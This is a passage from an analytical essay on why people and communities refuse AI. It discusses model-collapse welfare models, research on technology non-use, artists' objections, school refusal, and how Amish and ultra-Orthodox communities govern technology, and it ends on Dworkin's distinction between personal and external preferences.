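Some evidence suggests that businesses face similar pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which factories installed or upgraded robots after learning they were behind their competitors. This shows that adoption by some firms leads others to adopt, but not that any of them would prefer a world without the robots.

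### A model in which everyone ends up worse off

A trap can also arise without anyone fearing being left out. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a model in which pairs of people produce something together and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because models trained on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety ("model collapse").

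In one of the paper's examples, a person's own work adds 4.5 to the joint benefit and takes 2 in effort. If both partners do their own work, they share a benefit of 9, and each is left with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 in effort and is as good as human work at first, so the first person to switch gets 3. Others copy them. By the time half the population uses AI, the value of its work has fallen from 4.5 to 3.5. A person who switches now still saves 0.5 in effort but makes the joint product worse by 1. Their partner bears half of that loss, so the person's own loss equals the effort saved, and nobody has a reason to switch in either direction. Everyone now gets 2.25, including the people who still do their own work, compared with 2.5 before AI arrived.

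Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare in their model if people were willing to do the task without it and the quality of its work falls steeply enough, as more people use it, that some still do the task themselves. When quality falls less, AI can raise welfare. In the same example, if AI's work loses only 0.4 in value when everyone uses it, everyone ends up with 2.6, slightly more than before. AI also raises welfare in the model for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, which may include transcribing recorded meetings.

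In their abstract, Baumann and colleagues go further and predict that, without intervention, individually rational use will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce collective welfare. Their model doesn't support that much confidence. It assumes that AI never does better work than people and that AI deteriorates as use grows. So far, AI models have improved while use has grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average value users put on AI rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, which they call unsurprising given the improvement in models. Baumann and colleagues have shown that sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off, including people who never felt any pressure to conform, but their model can't establish how often this happens with AI.

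### What a study of AI in general would have to measure

The $124.50 figure corresponds to the first question the students were asked, which was how much they would need to be paid to give up a product while everyone else kept it. To find out whether people want AI to exist, researchers would also have to ask how much people would pay, or need to be paid, for nobody to have it. TikTok users needed to be paid to give it up alone but would pay for nobody to have it, so the first answer can't stand in for the second.

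The figure for AI might not turn negative too. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about 83% of users used AI to look for information, and someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe loses nothing when the neighbours do the same. Revealed preference is probably a fair guide for such uses. Traps are more likely where people compete, as they do for grades, jobs and freelance work. Researchers would therefore have to ask about different uses separately. They should also separate out people whose jobs require them to use AI, because their use mostly reflects what their employers want.

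A study of whether people want AI to exist would have to include non-users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed only users, which makes sense for measuring how much people would need to be paid to give up AI, but it leaves out the people who may be hurt most by others' use. The study would also have to cover AI built into search engines and customer service, which the researchers say their respondents may not have fully considered. People who refuse exposure to AI may object to those uses in particular.

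Deciding who counts as "everyone" would be harder for AI than for social media. A campus is a reasonable approximation for social media, since the students estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students. But a translator competes with every translator and agency that might take the same job. Researchers could pay a school class or an office to stop using AI together, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may find such an offer more believable in a small group. The class would still compete with students at other schools who had AI, though. A month's break would also be too short to restore lost skills or jobs, so people might value it very differently from a world where AI had never spread.

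The study would also have to find out why people would pay to be rid of AI. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build AI may pay even if they would lose nothing by not using it. That person wants no AI but isn't in a trap. Asking people how they would fare if they alone stopped using AI would help to distinguish such people from those who are trapped.

AI can benefit people who don't use it or don't know they depend on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude these effects from their total, along with the harms, and give changes in the pace of scientific discovery as an example. The student experiment set aside other people's losses by promising to compensate them, but nobody could compensate every patient who might have benefited from a drug found with AI. A respondent might gladly pay $20 a month for a world without AI, then reconsider after learning who would lose from it. Researchers should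 therefore ask respondents first about their own lives, then again after describing what others would gain or lose, and report the two answers separately.

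## What has research on technology refusal found?

How much people would pay to be rid of AI doesn't show whether they have good reasons for wanting that. Research on people who avoid technologies is more helpful, and much of it predates ChatGPT. Since the early 2000s, researchers in this field have gradually stopped treating every non-user as a future user and begun to ask what non-users do and why.

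### From future users to people with reasons

The older view draws on Everett Rogers's model of how inventions spread. A few innovators take up a technology first, the majority follow, and "laggards" come last. Satchell and Dourish (2009), in *Beyond The User*, object that this model covers only people who don't use a technology yet. Under the model, people who will never want it are too rare to matter, and the designer's job is to turn the remaining non-users into users. In one paper they mention, about an early system for tracking people around a workplace, privacy concerns mattered as a threat to the project's success, so the problem became how to win over the people who objected.

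In 2003 the sociologist Sally Wyatt sorted people who weren't on the internet by whether they had ever used it and whether staying off it was their own choice.

| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | Excluded |
| Used it and stopped | Rejectors | Expelled |

Some people don't fit in the table. Satchell and Dourish describe "disenchantment", in which people use a technology grudgingly and miss what it replaced. They also describe "displacement", in which someone else uses the technology for them, as when one villager with a telephone takes messages for the others. Baumer, Ames and colleagues (2015), in *Why study technology non-use?*, add the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using a technology but hasn't. The respondent to the British survey who used AI every day and wished it "wasn’t a thing" comes close to being a lagging resister.

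Satchell also worked on a public digital screen planned for inner-city housing developments. Some residents wanted local, personalised information. Others opposed the screen because they valued the anonymity of the city, and ideally wanted it to shut down whenever they walked past. The team designed a prototype that looked like a picture of a city skyline. The colour of the sky showed air quality and the sun showed the temperature, and anyone who wanted more could download the data to a phone. The design was a thoughtful response to the residents who opposed a screen, but it didn't give them the option of having no screen.

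*Beyond The User* draws on conversations and on studies made for other purposes, and Satchell and Dourish say that their data are not systematic. The data show different kinds of non-user but not how common each kind is. Some recent surveys help estimate this for AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports on 373 people in an Italian survey who didn't use chatbots. About 60% had decided against them, out of preference or because they saw no use for them, while the rest didn't know that chatbots existed or couldn't use them. But only 32% of those who had decided against chatbots said they had no interest at all in using them in the future.

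Ethical objections are rarer still among some professionals. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 23% of the 38 respondents who did not use AI for work said they lacked the skills or time, and 21% said they didn't need it. Worries about copyright, about privacy and ethics, and about people losing their skills each accounted for less than 10%. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) reports two meanings of "not needed" in 210 written explanations from scientists who write code. Some thought their programming was too simple to require AI and others already had resources that did the same job, so neither group was objecting to AI. Non-users are not all future users, but it would also be a mistake to treat them all as principled refusers.

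### Informed refusal

Before a medical study, a researcher explains the risks and asks the patient to agree. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) points out that the phrase "informed consent" links receiving information with saying yes, and that patients may hear the request as advice. In one study Benjamin cites, 38% of patients in clinical trials said they had joined to comply with their doctor's request. Under informed refusal, the counterpart to informed consent, whoever gives the information expects that people may well decline, and the institution makes it possible for them to do so.

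One of Benjamin's cases shows what happens when an institution offers a choice without doing this. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot project that used genetic ancestry tests and isotope analysis, which looks for chemical traces of where a person has lived, to check asylum seekers' nationality. Somalis escaping persecution could get asylum, but if the tests suggested that an applicant came from Kenya, officials scheduled a deportation. Scientists objected that neither method can establish nationality, since people move and many borders divide ethnic groups. An applicant who understood this had an excellent reason to refuse the tests.

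Officially, applicants gave their saliva, hair and nails voluntarily. But the agency's protocol allowed a caseworker to draw "a negative inference" about the credibility of anyone who declined. Benjamin describes this as an automatic penalty, which slightly overstates it, because the protocol also required other compelling evidence and said declining must not be the main reason for rejecting a claim. Still, someone facing deportation could hardly rely on those limits. The public objections came from refugee advocates, academic scientists and a journalist. Benjamin concludes that institutions should build in the right to refuse, because otherwise refusal depends on the courage of the people with the most to lose.

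By this standard, a job applicant would need to know what an AI system does, not just that it is in use, and be able to decline it without the employer holding that against them.

### Refusal as a way of taking part

The people in Benjamin's cases were mostly answering requests that others had designed. Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, argue that people who refuse are designers too, because their absence puts pressure on the people who build the technology. Zong and Matias assess a refusal by its autonomy (whether it serves individual or collective interests), its timing (whether it reacts to harm or prevents it), its power to change things, and what people lose by refusing.

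One of their examples is a First Nations community that makes governments and academics follow the community's own rules for research. Its members act together before anyone collects the data, so researchers who want the data have to change how they work, and no member has to turn them away alone. Another example is a family that tries to keep online shops from collecting its data. The family also acts in advance, but it takes on all the inconvenience itself, and the shops go on tracking everyone else. Both have good reasons to refuse, but only the community's refusal is likely to change much.

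Calling refusal a form of participation carries a risk. The residents who opposed the public screen in a sense participated in its design, and the result was a subtler screen. An AI company could likewise treat people who stay away as a source of ideas for a more attractive product. But Zong and Matias's definition of refusal also includes a firmer "no", in which people reject the goals and authority of whoever collects the data. They say that refusers design "alternate social configurations", and an office that keeps its human translators would count as one.

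### What people refuse when they refuse AI

In *AI refusal*, Lynch and Dekeyser (2026) introduce a special issue of the journal *Cultural Geographies* whose papers differ on what people refuse when they refuse AI. Lynch and Dekeyser see AI as a cultural regime as well as a technology, so people may be refusing its effects on art, identity or knowledge rather than a particular program. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* lists refusal as one of four ways people defy the idea that AI is inevitable.

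The Luddites show how easily outsiders misjudge what people are refusing. These English textile workers broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and their name now stands for hating technology. Satchell and Dourish, following the historian E. P. Thompson, write that the Luddites were fighting the loss of the old ways of setting prices as the free market and industrial capitalism took over. They did not object to new technology as such, but saw the machines as both a symbol of this change and a means to it. In a podcast from the University of Minnesota Press, Dekeyser says the Luddites rejected particular machines for particular reasons, whereas computing is now so widespread that people find it hard to think outside it.

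*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* is based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the artists through Reddit and Twitter and interviewed each for about an hour between March and May 2024. They then labelled and grouped the ideas that recurred in the transcripts. Eight of the artists never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did.

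Many of the artists objected to companies training models on art without asking, and some called it theft. One had stopped posting work online and shared it only in person, not trusting companies to respect an opt-out. Others refused to use the models, partly out of loyalty to people whose jobs were at risk. One had asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept and afterwards felt that she had betrayed her values. The artists also resented people who passed off AI images as their own work.

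Few of them refused AI entirely. A science-fiction writer would never use it for her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. Several objected less to private use than to use for profit. Some liked the strange pictures early image models produced but disliked the newer, more realistic ones. One wished artists would spend less time debating whether to use AI at all and more on workers' rights.

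Different changes would therefore satisfy different artists. One thought a model trained with artists' consent would be more ethical. Another agreed but worried that such a model might make images that demean people. No licence would satisfy artists who value a work because a particular person made it.

Refusing AI also created new problems for the artists. People looking for signs of AI sometimes falsely accused artists of using it, and some artists had started recording themselves at work as proof that they had not.

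### Refusing on behalf of a school

A school that refuses AI also decides for its pupils and teachers. In *Refusing Educational Technology* (2026), Shah, Stroupe and colleagues define refusal as blocking a technology's entry to protect "a place and a people" when one can reasonably expect more harm than good. They argue against "critical optimism", the view that a technology does serious damage but people can still steer it towards good ends. They quote a university syllabus and reasonably question the purpose of its criticism, since it told students that using large language models would make them complicit in the theft of labour, then encouraged them to use the models to produce better work in less time.

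Shah and colleagues argue that schools should start out cautious about generative AI and ready to refuse it, much as doctors test new drugs for years before general use. They note that silent films and online courses both came with grand promises for education but changed classrooms little. Research so far does not consistently show that generative AI helps students learn, and children would be the ones harmed by a mistake. This argument is a good reason to make sellers produce evidence. It doesn't show that AI will do more harm than good in schools, and Shah and colleagues say themselves that nobody knows what it will do at scale. Pupils also lose something while the school waits if a tool would have helped them.

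Shah and colleagues suggest that teachers present not using a technology as a legitimate choice, that staff sidestep orders to adopt it, and that school leaders delay it or set conditions. One teacher, whose district required staff to attend training sponsored by an AI company, joined other teachers and university researchers to investigate whether the technology could help with a real teaching problem. Her response, like the small trials Shah and colleagues recommend to school leaders, is closer to asking for evidence than to refusing, and much of what they call refusal is in practice keeping the option to decline until there is evidence.

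### The value of effort

Some reasons for refusing AI do not depend on evidence of harm. In *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, Downes and Mines of Victoria University of Wellington reply to the common belief that people avoid AI out of fear or ignorance. They argue that declining AI can be rational even when it gives the same result with less work, because effort has value that efficiency can't replace. People develop themselves by mastering something difficult, so a would-be painter gains little from a picture that AI made. Effort also shows that someone cares, which is why a condolence note written by AI may disappoint the person who receives it. And many people believe that hard work makes them good.

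The third reason is the weakest. Downes and Mines say that society teaches people to admire hard work, which explains why some resist AI but doesn't show that they are right to. The other two reasons are strong, but they support different kinds of refusal. A painter can go on learning to paint while everyone else generates pictures, so self-development mainly supports personal refusal. The person who receives the note has an interest in how somebody else wrote it, which comes closer to supporting refusal of exposure. Neither reason gives much support for stopping strangers from using AI to write business emails.

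Better technology may make no difference to people with such reasons. Baumer and colleagues describe a study of enthusiasts who prefer analogue synthesizers from the 1970s to software that sounds the same in blind tests. The enthusiasts want to preserve the equipment and practices behind the music they love.

Georgia Tech's *AI Veganism* compares people who abstain from AI with vegans. Both may object to where a product comes from, its effect on the environment or what it might do to them, and these reasons don't automatically fade as the product becomes familiar. Many people who avoid AI are students, who usually adopt new technology early, so they don't look like typical late adopters. The comparison suggests that refusal could last without becoming common, since even the highest estimates put vegans at only about 4% of Americans. It works less well for exposure, because a patient may not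 know that a clinic uses AI, whereas vegans can usually see what is on the menu.

### How far the evidence goes

A sample of fifteen artists can't show how common their views are. The researchers invited people with positive and negative attitudes to AI, but mostly critics responded, and the team then chose to focus on why they were sceptical. None of the participants was Black, the oldest to give an age was 33, and only one made a living mainly from art. The interviews date from early 2024, when people still checked for AI images by counting fingers. But even a small sample can refute the claim that people refuse AI only because they don't understand it.

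Refusal may also be open mainly to people with enough money or job security. Benjamin calls it an "at times privileged" gesture and notes that people can refuse only what someone has offered them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher who refuses could face a reprimand or lose the job, and Mac Eoghain, the Irish translator, still takes agency work to pay his bills. These constraints affect people's ability to refuse more than their wish to do so. The interview study cites an American survey in which non-binary, transgender and disabled people viewed AI more negatively than socially dominant groups did. If people with less money or security refuse less often, then counting refusals will underestimate how many people would like to refuse.

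Many of the researchers sympathise with the people they study. Shah and colleagues say openly that they want refusal to become normal, and the interview study ends by urging other researchers to contest the dominant visions of AI. Sympathetic researchers are good at drawing out people's reasons, but they may be slower to check the facts behind them. Benjamin, for example, describes Sethe Hart, who was raising a 15-year-old granddaughter with sickle cell disease. When a lung specialist recommended an inhaler, Hart decided that the two of them would walk every day instead, and predicted that the clinic would credit the inhaler for any improvement. Benjamin presents this as an informed refusal based on long experience of clinics, but does not report whether the girl's breathing improved, so a reader can accept that Hart had reasons and still worry about the child.

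Researchers also know little about people who stop refusing. Baumer and colleagues mention smartphone resisters who expected to give in eventually. In the AI studies, researchers questioned people only once. An artist who objected to unpaid use of training data might start using AI because a company had begun to pay for it, or because an employer insisted even though the objection hadn't been answered.

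Despite these weaknesses, the research shows that people can understand what AI offers and still refuse it for reasons that others can follow. Developers therefore have no good reason to treat every refusal as a lack of knowledge that education would fix, or to deny refusers standing. But people who want AI can have considered reasons too. The interview study cites research on disabled artists who use generative AI to work in media they couldn't use before, and who think carefully about when using it fits their values. Studies of refusal can't settle how to choose between those artists and an artist who wants nobody to use such models.

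## What do the Amish show about refusing a technology together?

The Amish, a Christian group best known for plain dress and horse-drawn buggies, decide together which technologies their members may use, whereas the artists and teachers in studies of AI refusal mostly had to decide alone. In Harding's *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live ‘Like The Amish’ As Technology Replaces Human Workers*, Gates cites the Amish as people who "don’t live at the technology frontier" and predicts that a lot of humanity may make the same choice.

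The Amish stay behind the technological frontier, but they don't reject technology as such. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), they reject television, radio and personal computers outright but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some modern farm equipment. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a shop full of state-of-the-art machinery but doesn't want a cell phone for himself or his family.

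The Amish judge a technology by how it would affect their community. Wetmore (2007) writes in *Amish Technology* that it must reinforce Amish values as well as conform to them. Owning a car is taboo, and the sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, explains that the taboo is there "to preserve a close-knit, face-to-face Amish community". Members may still hire a driver, but someone who has to arrange and pay for each trip will probably travel less than someone who owns a car. Most groups also forbid electricity from the public grid but allow batteries, which they find easier to control.

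### How a church decides

The Amish have no single policy on technology. Erik German (2026), in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, counts about 2,600 Amish churches in the United States, each of which makes its own decisions. A church, or district, consists of a few dozen neighbouring families. Its rules, called the Ordnung, cover dress and conduct as well as technology.

The telephone is a well-documented example. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes an account by a man from the Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch. Around 1910, some families installed telephones without waiting for the church to rule on them. Two women then gossiped over the phone about a third, who was listening on the same line. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not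 have them. Some members gave theirs up, while others refused and formed a splinter group. The man supposed that they had other disagreements too.

The leaders seem to have settled that case themselves, but members usually have more say. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains that leaders may allow a technology temporarily before raising it formally, or wait to see how it affects another district. The Amish also watch the rest of society, which CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* describes as their experiment. A bishop has a lot of control over which questions come to a vote and can decline to consider a device, though he will face pressure if enough members want it.

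When a question reaches a vote, adult men and women both take part. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, two objections are enough to leave the rules unchanged. Practice may well vary across 2,600 churches, but where this rule holds, a few people can keep out a technology that nearly everyone else wants. Outside Amish districts, a company can usually release a product without asking the people who would prefer that it didn't exist. Letting a few objectors block a technology is easier to defend in a church, whose members have agreed to live by common rules, than in a country.

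Members promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised in early adulthood, and they reaffirm it before communion each spring and autumn. Elizabethtown College notes that they know breaking the promise can lead to church discipline and perhaps excommunication. Churches can also put pressure on one another. Knowledge (XXG)'s *New Order Amish* says the ministers of the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania collectively forbade some modern machinery that many districts had already adopted. In 1964 the bishops barred four districts from communion for not enforcing the ban. Two years later, thirty families under threat of excommunication began holding their own services, and within about two months sixty-five families had joined the new group.

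The Amish can also change their decisions. Peaceful Societies (2007) reports that bishops later authorised community telephones, which let people make calls without a phone at home. Cell phones upset this compromise because they fit in a pocket. By 2007 the bishops strongly disapproved of them but didn't know who owned one.

Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes how one settlement handled mobile phones. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls, but several ministers feared that private texting would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would lead them to pornography. The settlement came up with the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the cellular network and draws its power from a vehicle. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call. It can't send texts or go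 online, and it is deliberately awkward to carry.

Ems often met people who owned cell phones although their church had a rule against it. Ems sees this as a freedom to adapt that members work out in conversation with their families and churches, not as hypocrisy. That may be too generous. Ems interviewed about 30 Amish "thought leaders", and a spokesman for some bishops complained in 2007 that members weren't respecting church authority over cell phones.

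### How far neighbouring groups differ

Scholars sort Amish districts into affiliations, whose members follow similar rules. A published comparison of 18 affiliations covers 15 technologies, six of which appear below. The Swartzentruber, Andy Weaver and Holmes Old Order groups all have districts in the same part of Ohio.

| Technology | Share of all Amish who use it (approx.) | Swartzentruber | Andy Weaver | Holmes Old Order | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Kalona, Iowa |
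|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor for fieldwork | 6% | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mechanical milker | 35% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanical refrigerator | 40% | No | No | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Indoor flush toilet | 70% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain saw | 75% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorised washing machine | 97% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All these groups belong to the same religious tradition and care about keeping their communities together, yet they disagree about chain saws. So a shared value doesn't settle which technologies to refuse, and outsiders can't work out the answer for a group. The variety also lets dissenters turn to a group with different rules. For example, the families who left the Lancaster churches in 1966 received communion from a more liberal Amish church in Ontario.

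### Amish users of AI

Some Amish people already use AI. Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, where a minister named Daniel Wengerd had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife. Wengerd had helped his church decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. A relative of his, whose church also bans smartphones, called ChatGPT from a flip phone to research an excavating machine.

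Such users are rare. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which draws on German's article, reports the local historian Marcus Yoder's estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. The detailed stories all come from one extended family, so they are weak evidence about Amish opinion in general.

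The Amish show that rules written for devices can fail to keep AI out. A church can see a tractor in a field and argue about it, but ChatGPT arrived through phones and computers that the churches had already approved. None of these accounts describes a church deciding about AI itself. The limits on devices still have some effect. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who uses chatbots for work, can't lie in bed asking one questions, because he has no access at home. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* repeats his remark: "When I go home, I’m riding a horse or feeding chickens."

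### What the state granted

Amish refusal lasts partly because American law has accommodated it. Wisconsin used to require children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from Amish churches kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from the faith. A court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court decided that applying the law to these families violated their freedom of religion.

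The decision was narrow. Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed that the Amish had lived this way for about three centuries, that they could not separate it from their faith, and that they trained teenagers for work and supported their own members without public welfare. The state therefore had too little to gain from another year or two of school. Burger added that a personal and philosophical rejection of modern life, like that of the writer Henry David Thoreau, would not be enough.

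Social Security, the American system of public pensions and disability insurance, raised a similar problem. Many Amish people object to insurance because they believe church members should look after one another. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed people from the Social Security tax if they give up their own claim to benefits and belong to a religious sect that opposes such insurance. The sect must have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and make reasonable provision for its dependent members. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying the tax for his workers. Congress extended the exemption in 1988, but only where employer and employee both belong to qualifying sects.

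These arrangements work because officials can tell who belongs to the group, and the group takes on duties that would otherwise fall to the state. People who leave Social Security stop paying the tax but also give up the pension. The exemptions also do little harm to other people, though they can do some. In 2013, Fillmore County in Minnesota began requiring homes to have modern septic systems, and some Swartzentruber families objected on religious grounds. As the Los Angeles Times reports in *Court sides with Amish in case that pits septic tank rules against religious beliefs* (2023), a district court found that protecting the area's groundwater was a compelling reason to enforce the requirement, but the state's Court of Appeals sided with the families. Under the law in that case, a government with a good reason must also show that no less restrictive measure would do.

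Few people who refuse AI would meet the conditions in *Yoder* or the Social Security law. Mac Eoghain, the translator who turned down post-editing, doesn't belong to a centuries-old sect, and his objection concerns a craft and a livelihood. The law protects the Amish as a religious group, so it offers little to someone whose reason is equally considered but not religious. The conditions of the tax exemption would also be hard to copy, because what a patient would give up by waiving the benefits of AI in medicine is much less clear than what someone gives up by waiving a pension.

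### Ultra-Orthodox rules on phones and AI

Newsday's *How an Orthodox Jewish scholar found an unexpected home among the Amish* (2026) profiles Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, who has compared how Amish and ultra-Orthodox, or Haredi, women talk about television. Haredi communities also want to keep out disruptive influences, but they rely more than the Amish do on rulings by leading rabbis and on technical blocks. The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* describes how Israeli rabbis first banned the internet completely, then allowed filtered access on home computers as people came to need it for daily life and work. For phones, a rabbinical committee worked with the country's three major mobile carriers to create a "kosher" model that blocks messaging, video, radio and the internet.

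This did not keep AI out either, because people can reach some chatbots by voice call or text message. A rabbis' committee in Israel can block particular phone numbers, but Israel National News reports that the United States has no equivalent. On 4 January 2026, more than a dozen Haredi leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss the problem. Keene writes in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they planned a communal fast and then an effort to ban AI texting or promote phones that block it.

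Their main objections would remain even if a filter worked perfectly. One rabbi at the meeting feared that people used to an agreeable chatbot would lose the ability to handle friction with others. The leaders also believe that struggling with a religious text is part of what makes studying it holy, so an instant AI commentary defeats the purpose. Downes and Mines make the same argument about effort in learning to paint, though for the leaders the effort is also a religious duty.

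Even the strictest rules leave some room for AI. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that senior rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic group also known as Ger, absolutely forbade any interaction with AI. But Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend*, found that the group's instructions forbid free conversation with a chatbot, even for earning a living, while allowing filtered tools that produce technical output under the guidance of an oversight centre.

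Enforcement has been difficult. A Haredi man told Spiriton that several of his friends had abandoned stricter filters because they made AI less useful for work. Filters also didn't reliably stop forbidden conversations. The leader of the Satmar Hasidim said that families could once keep a dangerous device out of the home, but that AI is everywhere and parents cannot supervise it. He told followers that anyone who knows of a person with a connection to AI must report it to the institution's administration, according to Israel National News. A community can enforce rules about visible objects with little intrusion, but when the forbidden thing is invisible, leaders must either tolerate it or watch people much more closely.

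### Members who disagree

A group that refuses together also refuses on behalf of members who would have said yes. Amish adults have promised to follow the Ordnung, but children have not. Justice William Douglas raised the children's position in a partial dissent in *Yoder*. Only one of the three children had testified about what she wanted, and he thought the Court should have heard from the others before allowing their parents to end their schooling. Burger replied that the case concerned the parents' rights and that there was no evidence of a conflict between the parents and their children. But a teenager who leaves school at 14 may find it harder to leave the community later, which would make their promise as an adult less free.

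Adults can also suffer for dissenting. Ems, who admires much about the Amish approach, writes that gender roles are strictly enforced and that shunning, in which members avoid someone the church has expelled, "can be devastating". ABC News' *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders to protect victims* (2026) is an Associated Press report on a November meeting in Ohio, where Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, told more than 100 others that church leaders often make things worse for victims who come forward. Two girls in an Ohio case told a court that their Amish community had rejected them because they "spoke up and told the truth".

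There is no evidence that rules about technology caused this abuse. But the social pressure that makes a telephone ban effective can also silence a victim, and it is hard to ask an outsider for help on a shared phone where everyone can hear the call.

AI can give dissenters the privacy that a close community denies them. Malki, a 21-year-old whom Spiriton interviewed, grew up in an insular Hasidic group and had learned to think of the organisations that help people leave as monsters. As her parents hurried to arrange a marriage, she began asking a chatbot about everyday matters, then about work, relationships and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She says she can't imagine leaving without it. AI helped her leave, which a rabbi could cite as proof that it breaks up communities, and Malki as proof that a ban would have trapped her. Treating the group's refusal as every member's preference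 would ignore hers.

### Can a community refuse AI as it refuses tractors?

Amish rules work well against collective traps within the group. If every farmer in a district gives up the field tractor, none of them falls behind a neighbour in the same church. Many of the students surveyed about TikTok said they would pay for this kind of agreement, but the Amish have a way to make one and keep it.

However, the agreement doesn't bind outside competitors. Ian Wengerd, an Amish man whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, told German that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, he would "have to shut my doors". Other businesses keep up more slowly. Ems describes a furniture maker whose customers had moved their ordering online, and who now receives their emails by fax through a service popular among the Amish. Such workarounds depend on people outside the community to run the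 internet, just as hired rides depend on someone else owning a car. Communities that refuse a technology can live alongside its users partly because those users do some things for them.

The Amish also depend on institutions that may stop accommodating them. Lawyers for two Amish congregations in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, complain in a letter published by First Liberty (2026), a religious-freedom law group, that the county moved its building permits online. The county brought back paper applications after a state legislator intervened, but First Liberty says that it then charged a $50 fee for them. The lawyers describe dozens of alleged violations and at least one person jailed after failing to keep up with fines and court dates. This is one side's account, and the dispute also involves building requirements that the Amish reject on religious grounds. Still, the Amish were refusing computers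 before the county changed its procedure, and their refusal caused officials almost no trouble until that change made it a legal problem.

AI makes this kind of dependence harder to escape. People may not know when a bank or hospital has used AI, and a vote by an Amish district can't change how those institutions work. The Amish are therefore a good model for groups whose members want to avoid using AI themselves, but a much weaker one for people who want to avoid being exposed to it, because that depends on what outside institutions agree to provide.

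The speed of AI development is another difficulty. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) argues that companies will release several new tools before a community has finished considering one, so the community may have to decide about AI as a whole. A rule against all AI would be simpler, but it would lose the careful distinctions that make the Amish approach attractive, such as the one between owning a car and riding in one. Scholars disagree about whether the approach can survive digital technology. According to Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, the psychologist Charles Jantzi fears that social media will eventually undermine Amish values, while Ems is more hopeful.

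Waiting to see how a technology affects other people also works only if others adopt it first and most of the harm stays with them. It is a sensible way to find out whether smartphones damage family life. It wouldn't protect anyone from an AI system that endangered everyone, and it would do little for translators who lose work because other people use AI. People with those worries want the rest of society to hold back too, whereas the Amish usually seek permission to live differently themselves, without asking their neighbours to give up driving.

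## Should a wish that nobody have AI count as much as a wish not to use it?

Unlike the Amish, people who want nobody to have AI ask their neighbours to give something up. Many philosophers think preferences about other people's lives should carry less weight than preferences about one's own, or none at all. If they are right, a government could respect everyone who declines to use AI and still set aside the wish that nobody have it. How much that wish should count depends largely on why a person holds it.

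### Preferences about other people's lives

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in the 1970s. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what one does or gets oneself, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. One wish can contain both. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black students. Excluding them would improve the applicant's own chances, and wanting it for that reason is a personal preference. The applicant may also despise black people, and wanting to exclude them for that reason is an external preference.

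Dworkin was writing about a common form of utilitarianism that says the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. Part of its appeal is that it treats people as equals, weighing everyone's preferences only by their strength. Dworkin argued that external preferences destroy this equality. Suppose three people in a town of ten want to talk to an AI companion, and having it is worth 3 to each of them. The other seven would never use it and aren't affected by it, but they dislike the idea, which counts as −2 for each. If only personal preferences count, the companion is worth 9 and the town should allow it. If external preferences count too, the total is 9 − 14 = −5 and the town should ban it. The three users then lose only because of what their neighbours think of how they live.

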